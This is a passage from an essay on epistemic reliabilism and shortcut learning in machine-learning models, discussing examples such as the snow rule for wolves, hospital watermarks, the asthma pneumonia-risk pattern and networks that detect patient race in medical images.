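For each variable k, this formula takes the difference between the two inputs and divides it by a measure of how much that variable usually differs from its median. It then adds up the results. When one compares loan applications, for example, the division keeps differences in income from outweighing differences in age. The formula is less suitable for images, because of the problems Vandenburgh found with comparing pixels.

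Buijsman adds that the changes have to be plausible. Some young birds recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak. To measure how reliable this is, we should vary the light or the shape of the beak, but not turn the spot green.

This restriction is less clear for the snow rule. A husky on snow looks a lot like a wolf on snow, so it belongs in the range. If we weight animals by how often they appear in the valley, 95% of those on snow are wolves, so the rule is right 95% of the time. If we give wolves and huskies equal weight because their photographs are equally similar to the original, it is right half the time. Buijsman describes the permitted changes as both plausible and probable, but a husky on snow in the valley is plausible and rather improbable.

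*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) also defines reliability through similar beliefs, and treats similarity as flexible to explain how people lose justification when they learn of a reason for doubt. The paper acknowledges that this counts some beliefs as justified too easily. If a ranger trusted a detector on a whim and then ignored excellent evidence for its answer, the ranger's belief might wrongly count as justified.

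### Fortuna's yellow barns

A process can be reliable over a well-chosen range of cases and still seem to succeed by luck. Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, defend an account of justification meant to handle such cases. In one of their examples, Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now calls every yellow building a barn. She happens to be in a region full of fake barns, but the only yellow buildings there are real barns. Her beliefs seem unjustified, even though her method never goes wrong locally. Athena has years of experience with barns, but the local fakes fool her. Her method is unreliable in that region, yet her beliefs seem justified.

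Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible environments. Graham objects that this is too demanding, since some birds recognise mates by beak colour, which works only in the right surroundings. Buijsman agrees with Graham and requires instead that the process be reliable non-accidentally. Athena meets this condition and Fortuna does not. Buijsman would still call Athena's beliefs unjustified if the region of fake barns were large and varied enough to fill the whole range of similar cases, though she might not be to blame.

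Whether this condition reintroduces the need for right reasons depends on what "non-accidental" means. Buijsman leaves a full account for later but suggests that natural selection, learning or training can make success non-accidental. If so, the condition doesn't exclude shortcuts. A classifier trained in the valley would learn to use snow because snow predicted the labels, and Zech's network could learn to recognise hospitals for the same reason. Fortuna would also meet the condition if she spent a year looking behind yellow buildings and was ready to change her mind.

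One could instead call success accidental if it could easily have ended. A single farmer could make Fortuna's method fail by painting a fake barn yellow. This definition excludes fragile shortcuts by considering more situations, so a pure reliabilist can accept it, but must then say how many more to consider.

Right reasons matter after all if success is accidental whenever the cue has no suitable connection with what makes something a barn or a wolf. The snow rule would then fail even in a reserve where nothing ever changed. But explanationists would still not get everything they want, because this condition applies to the process and not to what the believer understands. A ranger could satisfy it by using a detector that responds to shape, even without knowing that the detector works that way.

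Fortuna's case seems too weak to support this last condition. Her belief is flawed in large part because she generalised from one building. If she had checked a thousand, it would be much less obvious that she was unjustified.

### What more data can fix

Statisticians face a similar difficulty, the reference class problem. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) illustrates it with a court case. In 1991, officials at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on eight trips, and considered data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to the class of all smugglers and the class of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, and each class would have given a different estimate.

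A narrower class resembles the person more closely but contains fewer people, so its statistics are less dependable. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid this trade-off, because they use a huge number of features and still predict new cases accurately. This helps when the new cases come from the same source as the training data. It helps less with shortcuts, because a network with more features to choose from can also find more signs of which hospital an image came from.

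Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish the problem for one person from the problem for a model that makes predictions about many. In their example of the first, Alfred attended a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. We can't work out which figure to use by collecting more data about the other groups.

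They argue that the problem is much less serious for predictions on a large scale. Suppose two models assign probabilities, and each model's average prediction is close to the observed frequency in every group anyone has checked. Suppose also that their predictions differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of cases. The proof that this can't last has three steps:

1. Separate the cases where the first model's prediction is higher from those where it is lower. One of these groups must contain at least ε/2 of all cases.
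2. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the observed frequency.
3. Correct that model's predictions for the group. This reduces its squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and what happened. The error can't fall below zero, so repeating the procedure must eventually bring the models close together.

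The amount of data needed is manageable. Roth and Tolbert estimate that making two fairly good models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

An example with 10,000 wolves and 10,000 huskies from the valley shows what this does to a shortcut. One model gives a 95% chance of a wolf if there is snow and 5% if there isn't. The other gives 95% if the animal is wolf-shaped and 5% if it isn't, and shape is misleading for one animal in twenty on either background. Of the 950 husky-shaped animals on snow, 475 are wolves and 475 are huskies. The snow model gives each of them a 95% chance of being a wolf and the shape model gives each a 5% chance, so both models are badly wrong about this group, and the procedure moves both predictions to 50%.

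Both models are now more accurate in the valley. But at a sled-dog kennel in winter, where nearly all husky-shaped animals on snow are huskies, the correction has made the shape model worse by raising its estimate that such an animal is a wolf from 5% to 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to cases from the same source as the data. More data can show which of two models is better in the valley, but not whether the valley is the right place to measure them.

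### What would settle the disagreement

Users can often set the range for a particular model by stating, before they test it, where they will use it. If a park will photograph animals only on two named trails in winter, someone can count how many huskies stand on snow there and find out whether the snow rule is reliable. This way of choosing the range is principled because it depends on the users' plans and not on where the model succeeds, and it is probably the best one available for narrow tasks. But it would count Fortuna's beliefs as justified if she used her method only in her own region, which many philosophers would reject, and it is hard to apply to a language model that people can ask anything.

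To decide between pure reliabilism and its rivals, we would need a model that did well over every seriously proposed range of cases but relied on a feature that still seemed to be the wrong reason. The snow rule isn't such a model, because it would misclassify huskies standing on snow. If people who knew the full record of a suitable model still had no justification for believing its answers, pure reliabilism would be wrong whichever range we chose. If they did have justification, the objection to the snow rule would depend on the husky photographs that its test left out.

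## What makes a predictive feature a wrong reason?

A model could do well in every setting anyone cares about and still be right for the wrong reasons only if a feature can be a wrong reason while it goes on predicting the right answer. Whether that is possible depends on what people mean by a wrong reason. They usually have one of four complaints in mind:

- The feature neither causes the thing predicted nor results from it.
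- The link between the feature and the thing predicted is unstable, holding in some settings but not in others.
- Human experts would not use the feature.
- Using the feature defeats the purpose for which people want the prediction.

Different objections to a predictive feature are easy to confuse. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss the metal token in Zech's X-rays. One can object that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia, that it won't help at other hospitals, that no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it, or that the resulting mistakes could harm patients.

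Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things go together by chance or because of a third thing, and neither causes the other. But only 12 of the papers (4%) relied on causal ideas. About 44% objected that a correlation failed to carry over to new data, 28% that it was harmful and 18% that a person would not use it. Some papers made more than one of these objections.

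Another 36% objected that the feature was irrelevant to the task. This objection mostly restates the question rather than adding a fifth criterion. Bell and Wang's example is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, has labels for "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not for "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant. With a different list of labels, the angler might have been the core feature.

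### Causes, effects and common causes

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, use diagrams of causes to sort the features that a model might use. In their example, developers train a network to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from four hospitals. Some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each puts its own watermark on its X-rays. An arrow means that one thing affects another:

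COVID-19 → changes in the lungs → cloudy patches on the X-ray

COVID-19 → choice of hospital → watermark on the X-ray

Number of ribs (no arrow to or from COVID-19)

With enough data, the network will learn to ignore the number of ribs, because any association with COVID-19 would be a coincidence. It will use the cloudy patches and the watermark, since both predict the disease.

In this diagram, the watermark is an effect of COVID-19, just as the cloudy patches are, because having the disease influences where a patient goes for treatment. So the causal criterion, as stated above, does not classify the watermark as a wrong reason, even though it is a standard example of one.

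A rule that good features must cause the predicted outcome would exclude the watermark, but also the cloudy patches and every other symptom. Such a rule may not make models more dependable either. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used all the available features were more accurate in new settings than models restricted to features that influence the outcome.

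The causal criterion also rules out some good features. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so one could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. Neither causes the other, but the link between them is reliable. Similarly, falling air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm, and nobody thinks a sailor who relies on the barometer is unjustified in expecting a storm just because the needle didn't cause it.

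The snow rule can have the same causal structure as the barometer, with winter as the common cause of snow and wolves. The snow rule is worse because the correlation it relies on fails more easily.

### Links that change between settings

Bellamy and colleagues therefore call a feature a shortcut if at least one open path between it and the thing predicted changes when the model moves from the training setting to the settings where people use it. A path is open if it creates a statistical association between the things it connects. The direction of the arrows does not matter, so a shortcut can be an effect of the thing predicted, be a cause of it, or share a common cause with it. At a fifth hospital that uses no watermark, the path from COVID-19 to the watermark no longer exists, but the path from COVID-19 to the cloudy patches remains.

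On this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model. If they use the network only at the original four hospitals, and patients keep choosing hospitals the same way, the watermark is not a shortcut. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is informal, since they do not say how much a path may change before it counts as different.

They also argue that only causal knowledge can distinguish shortcuts from other useful features. This is true for developers who have only the training data, in which the watermark and the cloudy patches both predict COVID-19. But a test at a fifth hospital could also reveal the difference, even if nobody there knew why the watermark had worked. They advise removing shortcuts before training, for example by cropping out the watermarks, but admit that this is harder when the shortcut is an invisible trace of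 the scanner.

The instability criterion classifies some very superficial cues sensibly. A gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* (Velando, Kim and Noguera, 2013) reports that the size of the spot on a dummy head strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged. The chicks were evidently responding to the spot, since there was no parent. In a nest, however, a red spot within reach nearly always belongs to a parent, so the instability criterion does not count it as a wrong reason. If chicks have beliefs, it is hard to deny that a chick there is justified in believing that its parent has arrived. The causal criterion would count the spot as a wrong reason, because adult gulls have one whether or not they are this chick's parents.

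Some researchers combine instability with the causal criterion. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a tool for detecting shortcuts in medical images, describes them as non-causal correlations that predict well in the training data but are unstable under distribution shift. Its example of chest drains doesn't fit this description very well, because the link between collapsed lungs and drains is causal, and it breaks between treated and untreated patients rather than between hospitals. A definition based on instability therefore has to cover changes in the mix of patients as well as changes of hospital.

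### A formal definition

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define shortcuts mathematically by comparing pairs of inputs. For the snow rule, the two features are snow and species. One set of pairs contains photographs of the same species on different backgrounds, and the other contains photographs of different species on the same background. For each set, one calculates

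S = share of pairs given the same answer − share of pairs with the same correct label.

Call the result S(snow) for the pairs that differ in snow and S(species) for the pairs that differ in species. Snow is a shortcut relative to species if S(snow) is less than S(species). The size of the shortcut bias is

(S(species) − S(snow)) / 2.

The snow rule always gives different answers for two wolves on different backgrounds, although their correct labels are the same, so S(snow) is 0 − 1 = −1. It always gives the same answer for a wolf and a husky on the same background, although their correct labels differ, so S(species) is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is therefore 1, the highest possible value. For a model that never makes a mistake, both values of S and the bias are 0.

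Strangely, the definition counts snow as a shortcut for the shape rule, which ignores the background. Suppose the rule is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are random. It gives two animals of the same species the same answer if it is right about both or wrong about both, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so S(snow) is −0.095. It gives two animals of different species the same answer if it is wrong about exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so S(species) is 0.095. The bias is also 0.095, which makes snow a shortcut under the definition.

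Li and colleagues prove a general result that makes this less surprising. If a perfect core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut by their definition. They conclude that models almost inevitably risk learning shortcuts. But the example suggests that the definition partly measures ordinary error instead of reliance on a particular feature. A targeted robustness test would distinguish the two rules better. If someone replaced the snow in a photograph with grass, only the snow rule's answer would change.

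Even under a mathematical definition, whether a feature counts as core also depends on which inputs one includes. Li and colleagues call a feature core if two inputs share it exactly when they have the same correct label. In the early COVID-19 datasets that took positive and negative images from separate sources, an image's source met this condition. It stops being a core feature only when one adds images from elsewhere.

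### Features that experts would not use

People recognise objects mainly by their shape, while image classifiers often rely on texture. Li and colleagues mention that a classifier may label a hairless cat an elephant because of its skin. Researchers sometimes call texture a shortcut partly because people rely on it less.

This criterion is hard to apply consistently. Bell and Wang note that psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies, so there may be no single human way of seeing for a model to copy. Developers also often want a model to outperform experts, which it may do by using information experts overlook. Radiologists cannot normally identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but neural networks can. In 1904 a circus manager failed to notice the head movements that cued Hans to stop, but those movements were a very good guide to what the questioner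 was thinking.

Experts also use some of the features called shortcuts. A radiologist who sees a chest drain can infer that a colleague has already found something wrong. *Mask of Truth* describes a network that used pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, to detect an enlarged heart. The paper calls this kind of shortcut "medically understandable" and contrasts it with the network's unexplained use of image edges. Its claim that pacemakers and enlarged hearts have no causal link seems too strong, because some patients with heart failure get pacemakers, and heart failure often occurs with an enlarged heart.

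The hardest features for this criterion are ones that people cannot see. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs enough to change a network's answers, but too slightly for people to notice. They relabelled the photographs to match the new answers, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a second network on them. Most of the labels looked wrong to people, yet the second network did far better than guessing on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It had apparently learned invisible patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

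The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are artefacts of how networks process images or real patterns that scientists could investigate. The expert criterion would make them wrong reasons in either case, which seems arbitrary. For example, the ultraviolet markings on flowers help bees find nectar even though people cannot see them.

It is better to ask whether the features are unstable. They predict well in ordinary photographs, but anyone who can alter an image can easily disrupt them, so their stability depends on who has access to the images. Experts' disapproval is still useful evidence, because experts often know which correlations are likely to fail, but it is weak evidence about features they have never been able to observe.

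### Asthma and the risk of death

The asthma pattern mentioned earlier is the clearest example of how a correct prediction can defeat its purpose. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one system, which produced human-readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, but without hospital care they would have been at much higher risk.

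Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they were more worried about similar patterns they might not find. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

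About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on 9,847 pneumonia patients from the earlier project and tested it on another 4,352. It too associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and it did so for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as well. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, so making it readable did not greatly reduce its accuracy.

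The other three criteria don't clearly explain what was wrong with using asthma. Asthma influenced survival through the treatment it led to, so the link was causal. The link might have been just as strong at any hospital that treated asthma the same way, and external validation there would have confirmed it. Doctors consider asthma when they assess pneumonia, though as a reason for concern. The danger came from the plan to use the prediction to decide who needed hospital care.

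Reliabilists are right that the model was unreliable about the risk patients would face without care, but the available data could hardly have shown this, since patients with asthma had usually received intensive care. Caruana and colleagues add that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect better data. Correcting the asthma pattern might have lowered the model's score on the existing test data, because the pattern was real. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the model's rules and knowing how hospitals treat asthma. Their discovery is one of the best examples of the value of mechanistic insight, though the insight mattered because it showed that the model would be unreliable for the decision the hospital had to make.

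### The portable scanner

*Shortcuts causing bias in radiology artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the marks of portable scanners on intensive-care X-rays as spurious features, which models use instead of identifying disease. But staff often use a portable scanner because a patient is too ill to leave bed, so the mark can be real evidence of how ill the patient is. If pneumonia made the patient that ill, the mark is an effect of pneumonia. The link will also hold at other hospitals that use portable scanners for the same reason. A doctor would consider that the patient was too ill to leave bed, though probably wouldn't learn it from a mark on the X-ray.

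The mark becomes a problem when a doctor already knows what it indicates. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned in bed | 80 | 120 |
| Scanned elsewhere | 80 | 720 |

A patient scanned in bed has a 40% chance of pneumonia, compared with 10% for other patients. A model that flags every X-ray with the portable-scanner mark would flag half of the patients with pneumonia (80 of 160) and one seventh of those without it (120 of 840). A flag is therefore 3.5 times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without, which makes it useful evidence for someone who knows nothing else about the patient.

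A doctor at the bedside should already put the chance at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and the flag adds no information. If the doctor mistakes it for independent evidence from the lungs and multiplies the odds by 3.5, they rise to 7 to 3, or a 70% chance, because the doctor has double-counted the fact that the patient is in bed.

Testing the model only on patients scanned in bed would reveal the problem, because the model flags all of them. So a pure reliabilist can explain what is wrong without treating the mark as a bad reason in itself. But someone has to think of testing those patients separately, which is much easier if they know that the model uses the mark. Knowing which features a model uses can therefore help people decide how to combine its output with what they already know, even when its overall score is accurate.

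A prediction can also defeat its purpose by treating people unfairly. Bell and Wang discuss models that detect abusive posts. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so the mention of such a group is a real and stable sign of abuse. But a model that relies on it will also flag innocent posts in which people mention that they are gay. The complaint is partly moral, since the model may silence the people it should protect, and partly about accuracy, since it wrongly flags their posts more often than other people's.

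### Whether a reliable model can have wrong reasons

Premise 4 of the challenge to reliabilism is that belief in the outputs of a model that uses a shortcut is unjustified. This threatens reliabilism only if a reliable model can use a shortcut, and whether it can depends on which of the four criteria is used.

| Criterion for a wrong reason | Can a reliable model rely on one? | Example |
|---|---|---|
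| No causal link | Yes | Predicting tides from the brightness of the night |
| Unstable link | No, if reliability covers the same settings | Snow, where huskies also stand on it |
| Experts would not use it | Yes | Patterns that people cannot see |
| Defeats the purpose | Yes, about what the model actually predicts | Asthma and survival under existing care |

If a wrong reason is a feature whose correlation with the answer no longer holds in the settings that matter, premise 4 is plausible. But reliabilists can accept it, because this is the case in their dilemma where the correlation fails and the model is unreliable.

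The causal criterion distinguishes wrong reasons from unreliability, as a critic of reliabilism needs. But it also makes premise 4 hard to believe, because the premise would then imply that the sailor with the barometer is unjustified. A critic could restrict the premise to features that have no causal connection with the answer, not even a common cause. That would make the premise more plausible, but such a feature could match the answer only by coincidence, and a reliabilist who understands reliability as a propensity would not call a model that uses it reliable.

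The expert criterion has a similar problem. It allows a reliable model to have wrong reasons, but it would prevent anyone from forming justified beliefs based on a model that uses a real pattern experts could not see. Under the purpose criterion, whether the model can justify a belief depends on what the belief is. A doctor could have been justified in believing that a patient with asthma would probably survive under the usual care, but not in believing that it was safe to send the patient home.

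The invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues found are a harder test, because people may not know what, besides a deliberate attack, would make these features stop predicting the answer. Suppose one of them had predicted a disease correctly at every hospital for years. A pure reliabilist would ask how varied the hospitals had been and whether anyone could have tampered with the images. An explanationist would still want to know why the feature worked, but could no longer cite a failure as the reason for asking.

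## Models that detect patient race in medical images

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists normally cannot do, and nobody has fully explained how. The ability carries over from one hospital to another. A diagnostic model that relied on race could therefore pass external validation, and a radiologist looking at the same images would not see that it was relying on race.

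### Recognising race from an image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used nine image datasets. Three contained chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. The others contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. The researchers used patients' self-reported race and treated race as a social category rather than a biological one. They studied Black, White and Asian patients. They excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways, and groups such as Native Americans because there were too few patients.

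| Images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on images from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

The chest X-ray networks performed nearly as well at new hospitals. One trained in Boston identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 there and 0.96 at Stanford. Local practices, such as the use of the metal tokens in Zech's X-rays, are unlikely to explain their performance. Networks trained on images from a single hospital and a single type of machine also did well.

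The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were responding to. To test whether body size revealed race, for example, they used a model given only a patient's body mass index. It scored 0.55 at predicting race, barely better than guessing. The other explanations they tested accounted for little more.

| Information given to the model instead of the image | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
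| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diseases named in the X-ray's labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Bone density was another candidate, because Black patients have denser bones on average and bone looks bright on an X-ray. The researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the images to hide the bone, and the networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95. (Some bone may have remained visible.)

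The researchers ruled out disease less firmly. Networks recognised race well in X-rays with no sign of disease, which suggests that disease was not the main clue. But when the researchers trained a network on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, a drop they don't explain. The balanced data may have contained fewer images to learn from, or differences in disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest. The researchers acknowledge that many weak clues could also add up to a strong one.

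### Filtered and degraded images

Gichoya and colleagues also damaged the images to see when the networks would fail. One filter blurred the images by removing fine detail, and networks trained on them did well until the blur was severe. Another filter removed the broad areas of light and dark and left only fine texture. Networks still recognised race in images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

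Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and the models still guessed race slightly better than chance from images of 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise to the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

The clue to race was spread over the whole image. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that received only one of the top three squares scored 0.87 or 0.88, though one that received only the bottom middle square scored 0.60. Removing such a widespread clue would probably also remove the signs of disease, whereas a developer can crop out a watermark.

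### How hospitals take the images

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how staff take X-rays could explain the results, because in two of the collections all patients had gone through the same process, presumably whatever their race. But Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, contribute a great deal to networks' ability to recognise race, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). Lotter's article also reports that correcting for these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

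Staff usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand and from the front if they are in bed. If a hospital's Black and White patients differ in how often they are X-rayed in bed, the position of the X-ray is a clue to race. Like the mark of a portable scanner, it is also a clue to how ill the patient is.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether a model could identify race from shades of grey rather than from anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary of the study, a count of the pixels of each shade is enough to identify race, even though it discards every pixel's position. Both a patient's body and a machine's settings affect these shades, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters more.

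Networks recognise race better in some kinds of image than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately at several institutions but did worse on race, especially at new institutions. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that commonly differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

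### Encoding race and using it

A network can be trained to recognise race, but a network trained to find disease does not necessarily use race. Banerjee and colleagues therefore examined a network trained only to find disease. They kept its embeddings and trained a new final step to predict race from them. This new step identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but their experiments had not tested whether the models used it.

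Information can be present in an embedding without affecting the diagnosis. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The network reports disease if *x* + *y* is above zero, and *x* − *y* is positive for patients of one race and negative for everyone else. Anyone with access to the embedding can tell whether a patient is of that race. But changing *x* − *y* while keeping *x* + *y* the same never changes the diagnosis.

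In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) use a similar example with coloured shapes to argue that recovering race from an embedding is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses race. They then repeat the test from *Reading Race* on four networks, two of which had never been trained on an X-ray. The table gives the AUCs for identifying each racial group at Stanford.

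| Network that produced the embeddings | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to find disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to find disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Not trained at all | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned to use race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, yet its embeddings revealed race just as well as the diagnostic networks' embeddings did. The test evidently measures how much information about race remains in the embedding, and almost any processing leaves quite a lot.

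In another experiment, Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It diagnosed disease about as well as the network trained on disease alone, and the parts of its embeddings that best separated racial groups mostly differed from those that separated sick from healthy patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the diagnostic networks used race. However, some of their statistical tests linked race to the networks' scores, and they warn that their methods could miss a weak effect.

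### Shortcut testing

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses an attribute is to change how strongly the model encodes it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this in three steps:

1. They gave a diagnostic network a second task, predicting an attribute such as age, and trained many versions. In some versions, training pushed the network to encode the attribute more strongly, and in others it pushed the network to discard it.
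2. For each version, they measured how accurately they could recover the attribute from the embeddings and how much the error rates differed between groups.
3. They checked whether the versions that encoded the attribute more strongly also had more unequal error rates. If so, the network was probably using the attribute as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues count an attribute as a shortcut only if using it makes error rates less equal without noticeably improving performance. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model might have a good medical reason to use it.

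To check the method, the researchers altered the training data for networks that detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs. When they made patients with effusion about 11 years older on average than those without, networks that encoded age more strongly had much more unequal errors. When they matched the ages, this relationship disappeared. The strength of the encoding was therefore a poor guide to the inequality. Some networks from the two datasets encoded age about equally well, but their performance varied by 47% per decade of patient age in the first dataset and by only 1.6% in the second.

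The researchers then applied the method to race, using networks that detect an enlarged heart in Stanford X-rays. Versions that encoded race more strongly tended to have more unequal error rates for Black and White patients (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be perfect). Some versions diagnosed as well as the original and had more equal error rates. This is the best evidence so far that a diagnostic network can use race as a shortcut, although the method doesn't measure the size of the effect.

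The method can also show that a model's encoding of an attribute is not the cause of its unequal performance. A network for skin conditions encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, in whom acne is rarer. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on this inequality, so something else was probably the cause. For example, acne might look different in older people, or the training data might include too few of them.

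### Corrections at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same relationship on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, using various training methods and settings, to detect three conditions or to recognise healthy patients. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have a larger gap between Black and White patients in the rate of missed effusions, with a strong correlation of 0.71. However, a training setting might strengthen the encoding and widen the gap for separate reasons.

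The training methods designed to remove shortcuts or equalise error rates worked well on new patients from Boston, often with little loss of overall accuracy. But fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared the two for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a characteristic such as race, sex or age. In five, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak.

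One of their examples involves sex and goes the other way, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, a network was about equally likely to classify sick men and sick women as healthy. In Boston, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A hospital that relied on the developer's fairness test would not have known about this gap.

Among networks chosen using only the Boston data, those that encoded the least about patients' characteristics had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. Encoding may therefore be a useful warning sign, even though it doesn't prove that a network uses what it encodes. For race, this evidence is limited, because only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, recorded it.

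### Removing race from newer models

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the idea that encoding race causes unequal performance. They trained simple classifiers to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia, from foundation models' embeddings of the Boston X-rays. They then subtracted the average difference between Black and White patients from the embeddings and retrained the classifiers.

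Before the subtraction, race could be recovered from the embeddings with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing race lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which the embeddings encoded less clearly, lowered it by 0.018. Doctors would expect the larger drop, since heart failure causes many of the changes that the classifiers were looking for.

The gap in diagnostic AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before the researchers removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Some of this gap is probably noise from the smaller groups. The groups' average AUCs across all the findings were nearly equal, at 0.75 to 0.77.

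These results don't refute those of Brown and Yang. Kim and colleagues used simple classifiers on fixed embeddings, whereas Brown and Yang trained whole networks, which can use information in more complicated ways. A more flexible model could still recover race after the subtraction, with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also tested the effect on AUC, which can stay the same while the error rates at a particular threshold change, as nearly happened with the melanoma detector and the ink.

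Sutariya and Petersen tried a simpler remedy, cropping each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs. At a new hospital, the AUC for recovering race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and diagnosis was barely affected. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the new hospital but rose slightly at the original one. Cropping seems worth doing, but the improvement is small.

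### Finding the harm without finding the signal

Experts would not have uncovered any of this by inspection. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to judge patients' race, sex and age from 480 chest X-rays. The paper reports that a foundation model encoded this information "beyond human levels". The radiologists had not practised the task and might have improved with training. But nobody trains radiologists to do this, and a radiologist checking a model's diagnoses would not know which ones the patient's race had influenced.

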